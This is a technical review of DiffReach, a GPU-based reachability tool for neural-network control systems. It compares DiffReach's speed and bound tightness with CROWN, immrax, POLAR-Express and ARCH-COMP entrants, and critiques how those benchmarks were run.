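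The test can fail however large the guess is. With h = 1, the error in the example would be 0.5 + e, which never fits inside e, so the step must be shortened. The limit is stricter for some plants. The quadrotor's roll angle changes at a rate that depends on the tangent of the pitch angle, which grows without bound near 90 degrees. Once the computed range of pitch angles includes 90 degrees, no finite remainder can pass the test, even if the real drone never tips nearly that far. This may be one reason some of Shen and Chou's long quadrotor runs end in sets of infinite volume.

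The plant can also be a neural network. DiffReach then applies CROWN wherever f appears in the Picard formula, treating z and r in the same way. CROWN accepts only linear Taylor models, so DiffReach first replaces the Bτz term with an interval. Shen and Chou expect this to lose little precision because h is small. The loss is avoidable in principle at a control update, where τ is fixed at h and the term becomes hBz, which is linear in the state coordinates.

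### Preconditioning and the symbolic remainder

DiffReach also takes two techniques from older Taylor-model tools to limit how fast the remainder grows from one short step to the next. The first, preconditioning, gives each step new, well-scaled variables. DiffReach evaluates the previous step's Taylor model at the end of that step and rewrites the result as x = c + Sy, where every entry of y lies in [−1, 1].

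Centring the variables this way can make the bounds from interval arithmetic much tighter. For example, bounding the two terms of x − x²/20 separately for x in [9, 11] gives [2.95, 6.95]. Substituting x = 10 + y, with y in [−1, 1], turns the expression into 5 − y²/20 because the linear terms in y cancel. Interval arithmetic then gives the exact range, [4.95, 5].

DiffReach also stores a map from the original initial coordinates to the fresh variables y. Without this map, every step would start from a new box in y, and wrapping would return. Picard iteration works on the whole range of y, and DiffReach composes the result with the stored map before computing the box that it reports. The polynomial part then covers only combinations of y that can occur. The remainder has to hold for every y in [−1, 1], including combinations that no trajectory produces, so it is somewhat larger than necessary.

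The symbolic remainder deals with wrapping in the error terms. A program can keep the original error box and the product of all the matrices since then, and enclose the result only once, when it needs a numerical bound, instead of enclosing the remainder in a new box at every step. In the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation, this reduces the remainder after eight steps from 0.36 to 0.097, the same as joint propagation.

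A list of every past error would grow with the length of the run, so DiffReach keeps only a short window of them. In the rotation example, a short window keeps nearly all the benefit of the full list. If the program turned its list into a single box after every third step, the remainder would reach 0.107. The technique covers only linear effects. Where the plant multiplies an error by something else that varies, DiffReach uses interval arithmetic, and each pass through the controller turns r into an interval in any case.

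### What other tools pass between controller and plant

Shen and Chou acknowledge that earlier tools also alternate between a Taylor-model flowpipe and bounds on a network. They cite POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, and CROWN-Reach, a tool from the group behind α,β-CROWN. They write that these approaches "typically connect the two modules through interval-only interfaces", for instance by converting Taylor models to intervals before applying CROWN. That would put them in the first row of the table above, with a width of 3.6, compared with 2.2 for DiffReach.

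Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested a combination of roughly that kind. Their baseline uses α,β-CROWN to find the range of controls and Flow*, an established Taylor-model tool, to compute the plant's motion. It settled 2 of their 30 verification problems, while POLAR-Express settled all 30. The interface between the two tools is probably not the only reason, because POLAR-Express also encloses activation functions between curves where CROWN uses straight lines. But the baseline's bounds on the network were often tight, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute its poor results to the lost interaction between controller and plant.

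POLAR-Express passes Taylor models through the network without using CROWN. Its network step takes a Taylor model whose variables are the initial state and returns another in the same variables. At each layer, it multiplies the Taylor model by the layer's weights, finds the range of each unit's input, replaces the activation function with a polynomial plus an error interval on that range, and composes this replacement with the Taylor model. The plant therefore receives the control as a polynomial in the initial state, which can carry more information than DiffReach's linear function. POLAR-Express does compute intervals for the unit inputs, because it needs them to choose the polynomials, but CROWN needs the same ranges.

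For a ReLU on [−1, 1], a second-order polynomial leaves an error band 0.25 high, half the height of the band between parallel lines. Like other forward methods, this one fixes each relaxation too early. Wang, Zhou and colleagues reduce this weakness in two ways. For smooth activation functions, the program tries two polynomials and chooses between them only after composing each with the incoming Taylor model. In one sigmoid example, the polynomial that was more accurate by itself left a remainder nearly twice as wide as the other's after composition. The program also keeps remainders symbolic from layer to layer, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. These polynomials take a lot of computation. On a 12-variable quadrotor whose controller has three layers of 64 units, bounding the controller took 317 of the total 529 seconds, even with 12 CPU threads.

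Some methods kept the link before POLAR-Express. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) describes how Verisig, a tool from 2019, rewrote sigmoid networks as dynamical systems so that Flow* could propagate Taylor models directly through them. The paper's own method converts Taylor models to zonotopes and back. A linear Taylor model over a box already describes a zonotope, so this kind of conversion can preserve linear relations between the state variables that a conversion to intervals would lose.

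There is less evidence about CROWN-Reach. Its developers described it in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) and used almost the same words two years later in the report by Sasaki and colleagues. They say the tool computes linear functions that bound the controller, and the plant's Taylor models are "symbolically combined" with these functions. That sounds like the opposite of an interval-only interface. However, they say in both reports that a paper with the details is still in preparation. Shen and Chou thank the CROWN-Reach team for discussions, so Shen and Chou may know something that the short descriptions leave out.

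Both accounts could be partly right. A tool can draw a box around the current states, run CROWN on that box to get the control as a linear function of the state, and then substitute the state's Taylor model into that function. This converts a Taylor model to intervals before applying CROWN, but the control is still expressed in terms of the initial state. Precision is lost only in the relaxation, which has to cover the whole box. In the earlier example with two equal state variables, such a tool would treat the hidden unit as unstable, while DiffReach would not. If CROWN-Reach works this way, DiffReach still gains from how it passes sets, but much less than the phrase "interval-only" suggests.

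DiffReach can compute both the Taylor models and the network bounds in a single compiled JAX program on the GPU because its forms have a fixed size. CROWN-Reach can bound the network on a GPU but computes its Taylor models on CPU threads, and Harapanahalli and colleagues note that POLAR-Express has no GPU support.

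## Where the speed comes from

In a ten-step test, DiffReach ran about 100 times as fast as joint CROWN. Shen and Chou ran both methods in JAX on the same graphics card, so the GPU cannot explain the difference. The methods differ mainly in how far back each backward pass must go. Other speed comparisons in this field set a GPU against a CPU or compiled code against interpreted code, and some change several of these at once, so a speedup is hard to interpret without knowing what changed.

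### Fewer backward passes

CROWN runs a backward pass for each layer that it has to bound, and the pass for layer j crosses j layers on its way to the input. Take a network with four affine layers, three of them followed by ReLUs, as in Shen and Chou's test. Bounding one step takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 layer crossings, so a stepwise method needs 100 for ten steps. Joint propagation treats the ten steps as one network with 40 affine layers, which takes

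1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820

crossings. That gives the set at step 10. A program that starts afresh for every horizon, bounding one step, then two steps jointly, then three, needs 3,190 crossings in total.

Some crossings take more arithmetic than others because a pass that starts at a wide layer carries one row of coefficients for each unit in that layer. The last column of the table lists the number of multiplications for hidden layers of 96 units, the width used in the test, and an assumed five state variables.

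| Method | Layer crossings | Multiplications (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 100 | 11 |
| One joint run to step 10 | 820 | 262 |
| A new joint run for every horizon | 3,190 | 981 |

The differences are larger when counted in multiplications because the layers are wide. Within a single step, only the pass from the third hidden layer multiplies two 96 × 96 matrices together. In a joint run, the pass from each of the three hidden layers carries 96 rows back through two such matrices for every earlier step.

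Both columns are counts, and running time may not follow either one, because with matrices this small a GPU can spend longer starting an operation than doing the arithmetic. But if the joint baseline started over at every horizon, it did 32 times as many crossings and about 92 times as many multiplications as the stepwise method, which could account for most of the hundredfold difference. If it made a single joint run, the factors are only 8 and 24, and something else must explain the rest. Equal slopes may contribute, since they let DiffReach carry one set of coefficients where ordinary CROWN carries two, but this can save at most half the work.

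A more careful joint implementation would also need fewer crossings. If it keeps the inner bounds from the nine-step run, it only has to add the passes for the tenth step. Reusing bounds in this way reduces the total for all ten sets from 3,190 crossings to 820. Where one copy of the network feeds directly into the next, the program can also merge the last affine layer of one copy with the first of the next, because no ReLU separates them. This leaves 31 layers, and bounding step 10 takes 496 crossings.

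Some backward passes are unnecessary. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a C++ implementation of α-CROWN that first runs interval arithmetic through the whole network. Luna then skips the backward pass for any layer that has no unstable units or is separated from the input only by affine operations. This could remove many passes early in a run, when the sets are small and most ReLUs are stable. It helps less when a program bounds a large batch together, because a single set with an unstable unit makes the pass necessary.

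### Cheaper sets

Speed also depends on how many numbers are needed to represent each set. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, a box takes 24 numbers, and DiffReach's larger form, with the extra term for time, takes 348. A full Taylor model of degree 4 has 28,560 coefficients, and multiplying two of its polynomials takes up to 5.7 million term-by-term products, compared with 196 for two linear polynomials. Classical tools usually do far less work than this because they skip terms whose coefficients are zero. DiffReach's fixed forms keep the work per step small and constant but leave a larger remainder.

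### A calculation that suits a GPU

Researchers had adapted CROWN to GPUs years before DiffReach. Before 2021, complete verifiers typically bounded each case by solving a linear program. Linear-program solvers run on CPUs and are hard to parallelize across the thousands of small arithmetic units in a GPU. CROWN's backward pass is a chain of matrix operations, much like the pass that computes gradients during training, so it can run on GPUs and process many cases together.

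Xu, Zhang and colleagues built *Fast and Complete* around this similarity. They reported a speedup of about 30 times over basic branch and bound with linear programs, and up to 3 times over the best complete verifiers of the time. On the deepest image classifier, their verifier had to examine more cases, but it processed cases almost 140 times as fast as the verifier based on linear programs.

They also changed the search to keep the GPU busy. Splitting one ReLU at a time produces only two new cases, which is a tiny batch, so their program splits several at once and bounds all the resulting cases together. The current α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once, according to Li and colleagues.

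Reachability tools benefit in the same way when they split a set. Shen and Chou's tool took 2.1 milliseconds on a whole initial set and 4.8 milliseconds on the same set cut into eight pieces.

The gain from a GPU depends heavily on the batch size. In immrax's vehicle example, the GPU was slower than the CPU on a single box but 56 times as fast on 1,296 boxes.

### Just-in-time compilation

Python normally runs a numerical program one operation at a time. For each operation, the interpreter has to find the right routine, start it on the GPU and store the result. When the arrays are small, this overhead can take longer than the arithmetic.

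Just-in-time compilation removes most of this overhead. The first time a program calls a function, JAX runs it on placeholders that have a shape and a number type but no values, records the operations, and compiles them for the GPU. The compiler can combine several operations, such as a multiplication, an addition and a comparison, into one GPU program that does not have to write intermediate results to memory. Later calls run the compiled version directly.

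The code must be recompiled whenever the array shapes change, so Shen and Chou use sets of fixed size. A stepwise method can then compile one step and reuse it for every step. In joint propagation, the computation graph grows with each additional step, so ten horizons require either ten compiled programs or one large program that contains them all.

Compilation can take a long time. In immrax's pendulum example, setup and compilation took 57 times as long as the optimisation that followed. Shen and Chou report DiffReach's running speed but not its compilation time. Running speed matters more for a robot that repeats the same calculation many times a second, but a slower tool that needs no compilation may finish a single proof sooner.

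A training program can update a controller's weights thousands of times without recompiling the reachability code, as long as the function takes the weights as inputs. Changing the number of pieces or the size of the network generally requires recompiling.

### The same bound in JAX and CORA

In most comparisons, the tools differ in their mathematics as well as their software. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the software, because it tests the same formula in JAX and in CORA. The formula bounds the error from linearizing a nonlinear system around a chosen point. They need this bound for a robust controller.

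By Taylor's theorem, the error in each output of the system is

½ δᵀ H(ξ) δ

where δ is the displacement from the chosen point and H(ξ) is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, at some unknown point ξ in the box. The interval-Hessian bound replaces each second derivative with an interval that contains all its values over the box, replaces δ with its range, and multiplies the intervals. For example, approximate x³ around x = 1, with x in [0.9, 1.1]. The second derivative, 6x, lies in [5.4, 6.6], so the error is at most ½ × 6.6 × 0.1² = 0.033. The true maximum is 0.031.

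Fang and colleagues timed this bound on a satellite with seven state variables and three controls, and on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and four controls.

| System | JAX (ms) | CORA (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.218 | 11,570 | 53,000 |
| Quadrotor | 0.453 | 227,200 | 500,000 |

These ratios are too large to come from the GPU alone, and the two sets of times probably include different steps. Fang and colleagues label the times "online runtime" and say they ran their runtime tests on an RTX 4090. They do not say what hardware ran CORA or whether the times include any preparation. The JAX times almost certainly leave out compilation, which normally takes much longer than a millisecond.

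The CORA times may well include preparation. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, normally derives a system's second derivatives symbolically and writes them to files before evaluating them. The satellite has at most 385 distinct second derivatives, and its CORA time averages about 30 milliseconds for each. The quadrotor has at most 1,632, at about 139 milliseconds each. Evaluating short formulas on intervals should be much faster than this, even in MATLAB, and there is no obvious reason for each evaluation to take more than four times as long for the quadrotor. Symbolic derivation is a more likely explanation, since the quadrotor's formulas are longer and harder to differentiate.

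If so, the ratios compare the first use of one tool with repeated use of the other, so they do not show that JAX would be 500,000 times as fast on a second call. A fairer test would time preparation and repeated calls separately for both tools. The JAX times still show that a program can compute such a bound in well under a millisecond once it is ready.

The same experiment includes a tighter bound, also in JAX, which evaluates many of the second derivatives over only part of the box. It took 0.361 milliseconds for the satellite and 0.936 milliseconds for the quadrotor, about twice as long as the standard bound. In this case, changing the formula affected the running time much less than the software and timing method did.

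Hessian bounds also become slower to compute as systems grow. The number of second derivatives rises roughly with the cube of the number of variables, and a GPU can compute more of them in parallel without slowing down only until all its arithmetic units are in use. Computing the bound took 48 of the 88 milliseconds in each iteration of the controller's calculation for a group of coupled quadrotors with 96 state variables, compared with less than 1 of 15 milliseconds for the satellite.

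### What a faster language adds

LeCates and Wu's comparison of Luna with auto_LiRPA, which is written in Python, tests how much Python itself slows CROWN down. Both programs run 20 rounds of slope optimisation and use Torch, the numerical library behind PyTorch, for matrix arithmetic. The table gives average seconds per problem for four of the eleven benchmarks. All jobs had 40 CPU cores, and the GPU jobs also had an A100.

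| Networks | Luna, CPU | auto_LiRPA, CPU | Luna, GPU | auto_LiRPA, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 0.47 | 5.10 | 2.27 | 8.38 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1.23 | 6.77 | 3.79 | 13.08 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 1.41 | 6.19 | 3.94 | 13.06 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 44.88 | 136.59 | 13.32 | 25.37 |

Luna was faster on every benchmark, typically by a factor of two to three on the GPU. On the CPU, its bounds were tighter on five benchmarks, equal on four and very slightly looser on two, so looser bounds do not explain its speed.

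For small networks, however, most of the difference is probably start-up time. LeCates and Wu measured start-up time on two tiny networks, where Luna took 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8. These figures are close to the two CPU times for the sentence classifiers, which leaves little time for bounding. A reachability program starts once and may then compute thousands of bounds, so a faster start would hardly matter. The image classifiers are better evidence that Luna also computes the bounds faster, because it finishes about 12 seconds sooner on the GPU and more than 90 seconds sooner on the CPU.

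A GPU can also slow down work on small networks. In the table, Luna took longer on the GPU servers than on the CPU servers for six of the eleven benchmarks, and auto_LiRPA did for nine. The control certificates have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, about the size of many neural controllers. One such problem is too small to use all of an A100's parallel capacity, and preparing the GPU adds time.

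Luna cannot yet replace auto_LiRPA for most reachability problems. It supports addition and subtraction but not sines or products of two variables, which are common in the equations of vehicles and robots.

### Memory and multiple GPUs

Large batches and long joint runs can fill a GPU's memory before they fully use its arithmetic units. α-CROWN is especially memory-intensive because it can store separate slopes for every quantity it bounds. For the same ten-step network, one joint run can require about 4 million slopes for the lower bounds alone. In 32-bit numbers, that is 16 MB for each initial set, or 16 GB for a batch of 1,000. A stepwise run needs about 29,000 slopes at a time, or roughly 0.1 GB for the same batch. These figures again come from counting slopes, and a program can reduce them by sharing slopes between units, which loosens the bounds.

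Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tried to relieve the memory limit by dividing auto_LiRPA's work between two GPUs. They adapted two techniques for training large models. One of them, tensor parallelism, splits both the weight matrices and CROWN's coefficient matrices, so each GPU does part of every calculation. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, it reduced peak memory from 26,826 MB on one GPU to 13,513 MB on each of two.

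In deeper networks, tensor parallelism made the bounds looser. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic to compute the ReLUs' input ranges inside the split layers, because full backward passes would require the GPUs to exchange data repeatedly. On the smallest of three standard image classifiers, the final bounds matched those from a single GPU almost exactly. On the next, they differed by up to 5.6, and on the deepest by up to 792. The bounds remained sound, but this looseness would compound over many time steps.

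The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the stored weights. Each GPU collects the missing half of a layer's weight matrix just before computing that layer, then discards it. Every GPU still does the full arithmetic, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent on networks with at least 4,096 units per layer.

Splitting the weights across GPUs would not help much with reachability for small controllers, whose weights take up very little memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin met the same problem in branch and bound on an image classifier. Its weights took about 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB, so splitting the weights did not reduce peak memory, which rose slightly from 1,537 to 1,541 MB. An early version of their experiment had seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for the split version, but the single-GPU program had been enlarging its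 batches automatically and the split version had not. The advantage disappeared when they made both versions do the same work.

For many reachability problems, a simpler way to use several GPUs is to give each one different initial sets or different pieces of one set. Each GPU can then keep a full copy of the small network and compute its bounds without exchanging data with the others until the end. The bounds are as tight as on one GPU, and each GPU stores only its share of the slopes and coefficients. Dividing the work this way does not help when a single joint run is too large for one GPU, because smaller initial sets do not shorten the chain of steps.

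## Speed and tightness as measured

DiffReach's speedup of about 100 times over joint CROWN comes from a single experiment. Shen and Chou drew 128 initial sets at random and computed ten steps of reachable sets from each on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The dynamics model was a neural network with three hidden layers of 96 units and random weights. Joint CROWN's sets were slightly tighter because it bounds all the steps as one function.

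### What else differed between the two programs

DiffReach works one step at a time, gives CROWN's upper and lower bounds equal slopes, and runs as compiled code on arrays of fixed size. The baseline works jointly and probably uses ordinary slopes. Shen and Chou therefore changed both the schedule and the code, and they report no test that changes only one of them. Separating the two effects would take four timings, and the paper has two:

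| | DiffReach's code | Baseline's code |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | timed | not timed |
| All steps jointly | not timed | timed |

The missing timings matter to anyone who wants tighter sets. If the joint calculation took only ten times as long as the stepwise one when both ran in DiffReach's code, the other factor of ten would come from differences in the code. A user could then get joint CROWN's tightness in a tenth of the time that the experiment suggests. This is quite possible, since counting layer crossings attributes a factor of 8 or 32 to the schedule, depending on whether the baseline starts afresh for every horizon.

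Shen and Chou do not name the CROWN implementation in the baseline either, and describe the baselines only as having "GPU support in JAX". DiffReach uses jax_verify, a Google DeepMind library, so jax_verify is the most likely candidate for the baseline too, though the code could still differ greatly. Harapanahalli and colleagues point out that JAX cannot compile or batch a function that uses jax_verify's interval bounds until the user manually converts those bounds to another type at the function's input and output. A baseline without this conversion might run every operation separately from Python and handle the 128 sets one after another. Shen and Chou had to solve the same problem for DiffReach, so they may well have solved it for the baseline too, but they do not say so.

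### Why a random network may be easy to bound

The experiment may also make stepwise propagation look tighter than it usually is, because a random network can shrink the distance between its inputs. Flax, a common neural network library for JAX, draws weights with variance 1/n by default, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. About half of the ReLUs are on for a typical input. The squared distance between two nearby states, averaged over the units, therefore roughly halves at each hidden layer and stays about the same at the output. With three hidden layers, the squared distance falls to an eighth per step, so the distance falls to about a third. After ten steps, the distance would be about 1/33,000 of its initial value.

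Shen and Chou do not give their initialisation, or say whether the network predicts the next state or the change in state, so this calculation may not describe their network. If it does, the sets shrank at every step, most ReLUs soon became stable, and neither method could add much more error after that.

A trained model of a physical system usually cannot shrink distances like this. In one of Shen and Chou's tasks, a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table, and the model again has three hidden layers of 96 units. A block that the robot does not touch stays still, so two starting positions one centimetre apart must stay one centimetre apart. Sets of such positions therefore keep their size, and the relaxation errors from each step remain in them.

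The reported tightness is at least consistent with a network that is easy to bound. Joint CROWN could use separate slopes as well as joint propagation, but these two advantages together made only a slight difference. The paper includes trained networks, but it compares their reachable sets with sampled trajectories and gives no joint CROWN results for them.

### immrax and the infinite volumes

For continuous time, Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with immrax on the equations of a quadrotor with 12 state variables, again with 128 initial sets and a horizon of ten. They mention no neural controller in this test, so it seems to compare Taylor models with boxes, without CROWN. immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much looser, and up to 95 percent of them had infinite volume. Its sets remained loose when Shen and Chou split each initial set into 64 pieces and took the union of the results.

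Wrapping would explain most of this, since a quadrotor rotates. Splitting does little to reduce wrapping here, because 64 pieces are only enough to halve the ranges of six of the 12 variables. The result also depends on how immrax bounds the rates of change, and the paper does not specify which of immrax's inclusion functions the test used.

Shen and Chou attribute the infinite volumes to numerical overflow, which can happen even when the box itself is finite. JAX uses 32-bit numbers by default, and the largest such number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A product of 12 widths exceeds that once the widths average about 1,600. A box that large is useless for analyzing a drone, but its width in one variable may be much smaller than in the others. The failure rate therefore depends partly on the choice of volume as the measure, and fewer runs would have counted as infinite with the sum of widths.

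The average volumes for immrax leave out the runs that overflowed. If 95 percent of 128 sets fail, about six are left, presumably the ones that were easiest to bound. Their average is a poor guide to the volume immrax would return for a typical initial set, and it makes immrax look better than it was. A fairer comparison would average both tools' volumes over the sets that immrax completed and report the failures separately. Shen and Chou do report the failure rate.

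immrax does much better on some other systems, such as its developers' vehicle example, which has four state variables instead of 12 and a small initial box. The quadrotor test is good evidence that boxes are a poor choice for a rotating body in three dimensions, but it gives little information about slower or more strongly damped systems.

### Seventy-two state variables

The largest system Shen and Chou tried is a group of six quadrotors, each pulled toward the centre of the group by a spring-like force. It has 72 state variables and 18 controls. They let the initial positions and velocities vary by 0.05 and computed 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, or two seconds of flight. The table compares the run times with those for simulating samples. The quadrotor test used 100,000 samples.

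| Method | One quadrotor (seconds) | Six quadrotors (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffReach | 0.140 | 0.198 |
| Sampling | 0.260 | 2.246 |

DiffReach took 41 percent longer for six quadrotors than for one, although each matrix in its set representation has 34 times as many entries with six. The smaller problem probably left most of the GPU idle, so these two measurements are a poor basis for predicting the time for 60 quadrotors.

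For the position variables, which make up 18 of the 72 variables, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled region. Comparing with samples can only overstate the looseness, because samples can miss the extremes of the true reachable set. For example, if a coordinate depends equally on 12 independent errors, each uniform over its range, the largest of 100,000 samples would typically reach only about two thirds of the true maximum, and an exact bound would be 1.5 times as wide as the sampled region. A quadrotor's position depends mostly on its own initial position and velocity, so the samples probably fall short by less here, but some of the 37 percent excess width is likely to come from the sampling.

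The choice of uncertain variables also helped. In this test the initial angles and rotation rates are known exactly, and these enter the quadrotor's equations through sines, tangents and products. Uncertainty in position and velocity passes through much simpler equations.

A robot arm with ten joints was harder to bound tightly, even though it has only 40 state variables. Shen and Chou let each joint's initial speed vary by 0.1 radians per second and computed one second of motion. Without splitting, the computed range for the tip of the arm was 1.75 times the sampled width in one direction and 1.96 times in the other. The tip's position depends on sines and cosines of all ten joint angles, so errors in the early joints affect everything after them. The number of state variables therefore only weakly predicts how loose the sets will be.

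### Longer runs

A second set of measurements covers quadrotor runs up to five times as long as the paper's standard runs. The discrete-time rows use a learned model, and the continuous-time rows use the quadrotor's equations with a neural controller. Each number is the median ratio of the computed volume to the sampled volume.

| Length of run | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
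| Discrete time | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Continuous time, whole set | 1.86 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 18.62 |
| Continuous time, eight pieces | 1.92 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.04 | 6.24 |

DiffReach's two rows describe very different problems, so they don't show that its discrete-time method is stable and its continuous-time method is not. The discrete-time model has only the quadrotor's three position coordinates as state variables, and its input is a velocity command. It has to learn little more than adding velocity times time to the position, which is a linear function. The continuous-time system has all 12 state variables, including the angles and rotation rates that make a quadrotor difficult.

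Volume ratios also exaggerate the difference, because the two systems have different numbers of variables. A ratio of 1.89 over three variables corresponds to widths about 24 percent too large, and a ratio of 18.62 corresponds to about 28 percent if the continuous-time volumes cover all 12 variables. If so, the sets are about equally loose per variable after five times the standard length, at least in the median run that stays finite. The serious problem in continuous time is that some runs do not stay finite.

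Shen and Chou call a run unstable when its computed set reaches infinite volume. Without splitting, 42 percent of the continuous-time runs were unstable. Splitting the initial set into eight pieces along roll, pitch and yaw reduced this to 24 percent. The medians in the table exclude the unstable runs, so the whole-set and eight-piece rows describe different groups of trajectories.

Leaving infinite ratios out of the median can make an improvement look like a deterioration. For example, if five trajectories have ratios of 2, 2, 4, infinity and infinity without splitting, the median of the finite ratios is 2. If splitting lowers the ratios to 1.5, 1.5, 3, 6 and 10, every trajectory improves, but the median rises to 3 because it now includes the two trajectories whose ratios were infinite.

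A similar bias probably explains why the ratio rises from 2.16 to 2.98 with splitting at twice the standard length. Shen and Chou give the same explanation for the uneven results at intermediate lengths. The fall from 18.62 to 6.24 at the longest length probably understates the benefit of splitting, since the second number includes harder trajectories.

A median over all the runs would avoid the problem, because infinite values can be ranked above the finite ones. If the 42 percent refers to the longest runs, their overall median is near the 86th percentile of the finite ratios. With 24 percent of runs unstable, the overall median is near the 66th percentile. Both medians would be finite and higher than the published figures.

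At three times the standard length, both continuous-time rows in the table have the value 3.8261. Medians over different groups of trajectories would rarely agree to four decimal places, so one of the entries may be a copying error. Such an error would not affect the conclusions.

### POLAR-Express and other CPU tools

Shen and Chou do not compare DiffReach with any of the established CPU tools. The nearest substitute is a comparison of those tools with one another on their own benchmarks. In 2023, Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested POLAR-Express against six other tools on a six-core computer, with a small graphics card for the programs that could use one. They tuned each tool separately for every problem so that the computed sets would be about equally tight, then compared running times. This is a sensible way to reduce two measurements to one, but the results depend on how well the testers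 know each tool.

POLAR-Express solved every problem and was usually the fastest. For an adaptive cruise controller with 50 control steps, it took 2.8 seconds, compared with 3.7 for CORA and 1,980 for Verisig 2.0, another tool that propagates Taylor models through the network. CORA was faster on two of the larger problems, a spacecraft docking task (33.5 seconds against 45.5) and a satellite-style attitude controller (1.9 against 8.6). On the hardest problem, a 12-variable quadrotor, only POLAR-Express produced a proof, which took 529 seconds.

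Using 12 threads instead of one nearly halved the time for that quadrotor, from 1,007 seconds. On one of the smallest problems, using 12 threads increased the time from 0.17 seconds to 0.62, because starting and coordinating the threads took longer than the work they shared.

Loose sets also slow these tools down. The baseline that combined α,β-CROWN with Flow* was slow even though α,β-CROWN itself is fast, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues explain by noting that a large set at one control step slows the calculation of the next. On a quadrotor that follows a moving reference point, POLAR-Express finished in 13 seconds, while the baseline ran for three hours without reaching a verdict. DiffReach's fixed-size arrays largely remove this effect, since a loose set uses the same memory and operations as a tight one. A failing DiffReach run may therefore take no longer than a successful one, so run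 times are easier to predict but a short run time does not indicate a useful result.

Some of the tools had faults that a table of run times would not show. CORA's sets for the 12-variable quadrotor did not contain the simulated trajectories, so they were not sound, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues found signs of a similar problem on a smaller benchmark. CORA's developers have since released newer versions, which may have fixed the fault. RINO failed on several problems because it divided by zero.

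### The ARCH-COMP competition

The friendly competition ARCH-COMP gives a broader comparison, because developers run their own tools on shared problems. In the 2024 edition, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran all the programs on one server with a 64-core processor. Its listed hardware includes no graphics card, so CROWN-Reach, which can bound networks on a GPU, probably had to use the CPU. The table gives times in seconds for six of the problems and the four tools that compute sound bounds.

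| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 4.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 25.0 |
| Attitude control | 6.5 | 3.3 | 4.5 | unsolved |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 15.0 | 2.8 | 184 | 19.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unsolved | 68 | 1,520 | unsolved |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | unsolved | 130 | unsolved | unsolved |
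| Quadrotor | 215 | 3,465 | unsolved | unsolved |

No tool was fastest on every problem. CROWN-Reach solved all six, but on the last three it had to split the initial set into 225, 640 and 1,024 pieces. CORA proved the quadrotor safe in a sixteenth of CROWN-Reach's time, but could not settle the double pendulum or the standard navigation controller. JuliaReach took 10 seconds to prove the quadrotor safe, and could do so only for an initial box 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

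A fifth entrant, GoTube, solved the full quadrotor problem in 7.9 seconds and nearly all the other problems. Its guarantee is only statistical, at 90 percent confidence. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues warn that comparing it directly with the other four may be unfair.

The hardest problem for the sound tools was balancing a pole on a cart. None of them could verify it for the full initial set, although the system has only four state variables. The controller updates every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which requires 500 passes through the network, each of which can add relaxation error. The long-horizon results for DiffReach suggest it would have trouble here too, since its remainder also grows with every pass.

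The 2024 results also show how much a run time depends on what is included in the timing. One of the competition's problems, the cart with a rotating weight and a sigmoid controller, seems to be the same as one in the POLAR-Express tests, because the initial set, target, number of control steps and network size all match. JuliaReach took 19.5 seconds on it in the POLAR-Express tests and 1.3 seconds in the competition. With a controller that combines ReLU and tanh units, it took 19.6 seconds in the tests and 0.24 seconds in the competition, which is about 80 times faster. Faster hardware cannot be the main reason, because CORA took longer in the competition than in the earlier tests on both problems.

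The main reason is probably that JuliaReach by default runs each calculation twice, treating the first run as a warm-up, and reports the time of the second. Wang, Zhou and colleagues reported the time of the first run, which they considered fairer to the other tools. They found that memory allocation took up most of that time, but Julia, like JAX, also compiles a function when a program first calls it. The choice of run alone can therefore change the reported time by a factor close to the hundredfold speedup of DiffReach over joint CROWN.

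DiffReach does not seem to have entered the competition so far. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 edition by Sasaki and colleagues list developers of immrax, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach as co-authors, but not Shen or Chou. Shen and Chou's own paper does not use the competition's problems.

The competition's quadrotor would be a good place to start. Its initial box allows ±0.4 in each of six variables, compared with ±0.05 in Shen and Chou's swarm. CROWN-Reach splits the box into 1,024 pieces, which have a half-width of 0.05 in the three position coordinates but are wider in velocity. DiffReach took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor. If that was also for two seconds of flight, the required five seconds would take about 0.35 seconds per piece, or about six minutes for all 1,024 pieces run one after another. That is longer than CORA needed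 and about a tenth of CROWN-Reach's time. Batching the pieces on the GPU could make it much shorter, but the neural controller would add work at every update. The estimate also assumes that 1,024 pieces are enough, and DiffReach's linear Taylor models may well need more.

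## Tightening the bounds, and what it costs

DiffReach can bound an initial set in about two milliseconds, so a user who can wait longer can use the extra time to tighten the bounds. Shen and Chou tried two ways of doing this on one test problem.

| Method | Volume | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
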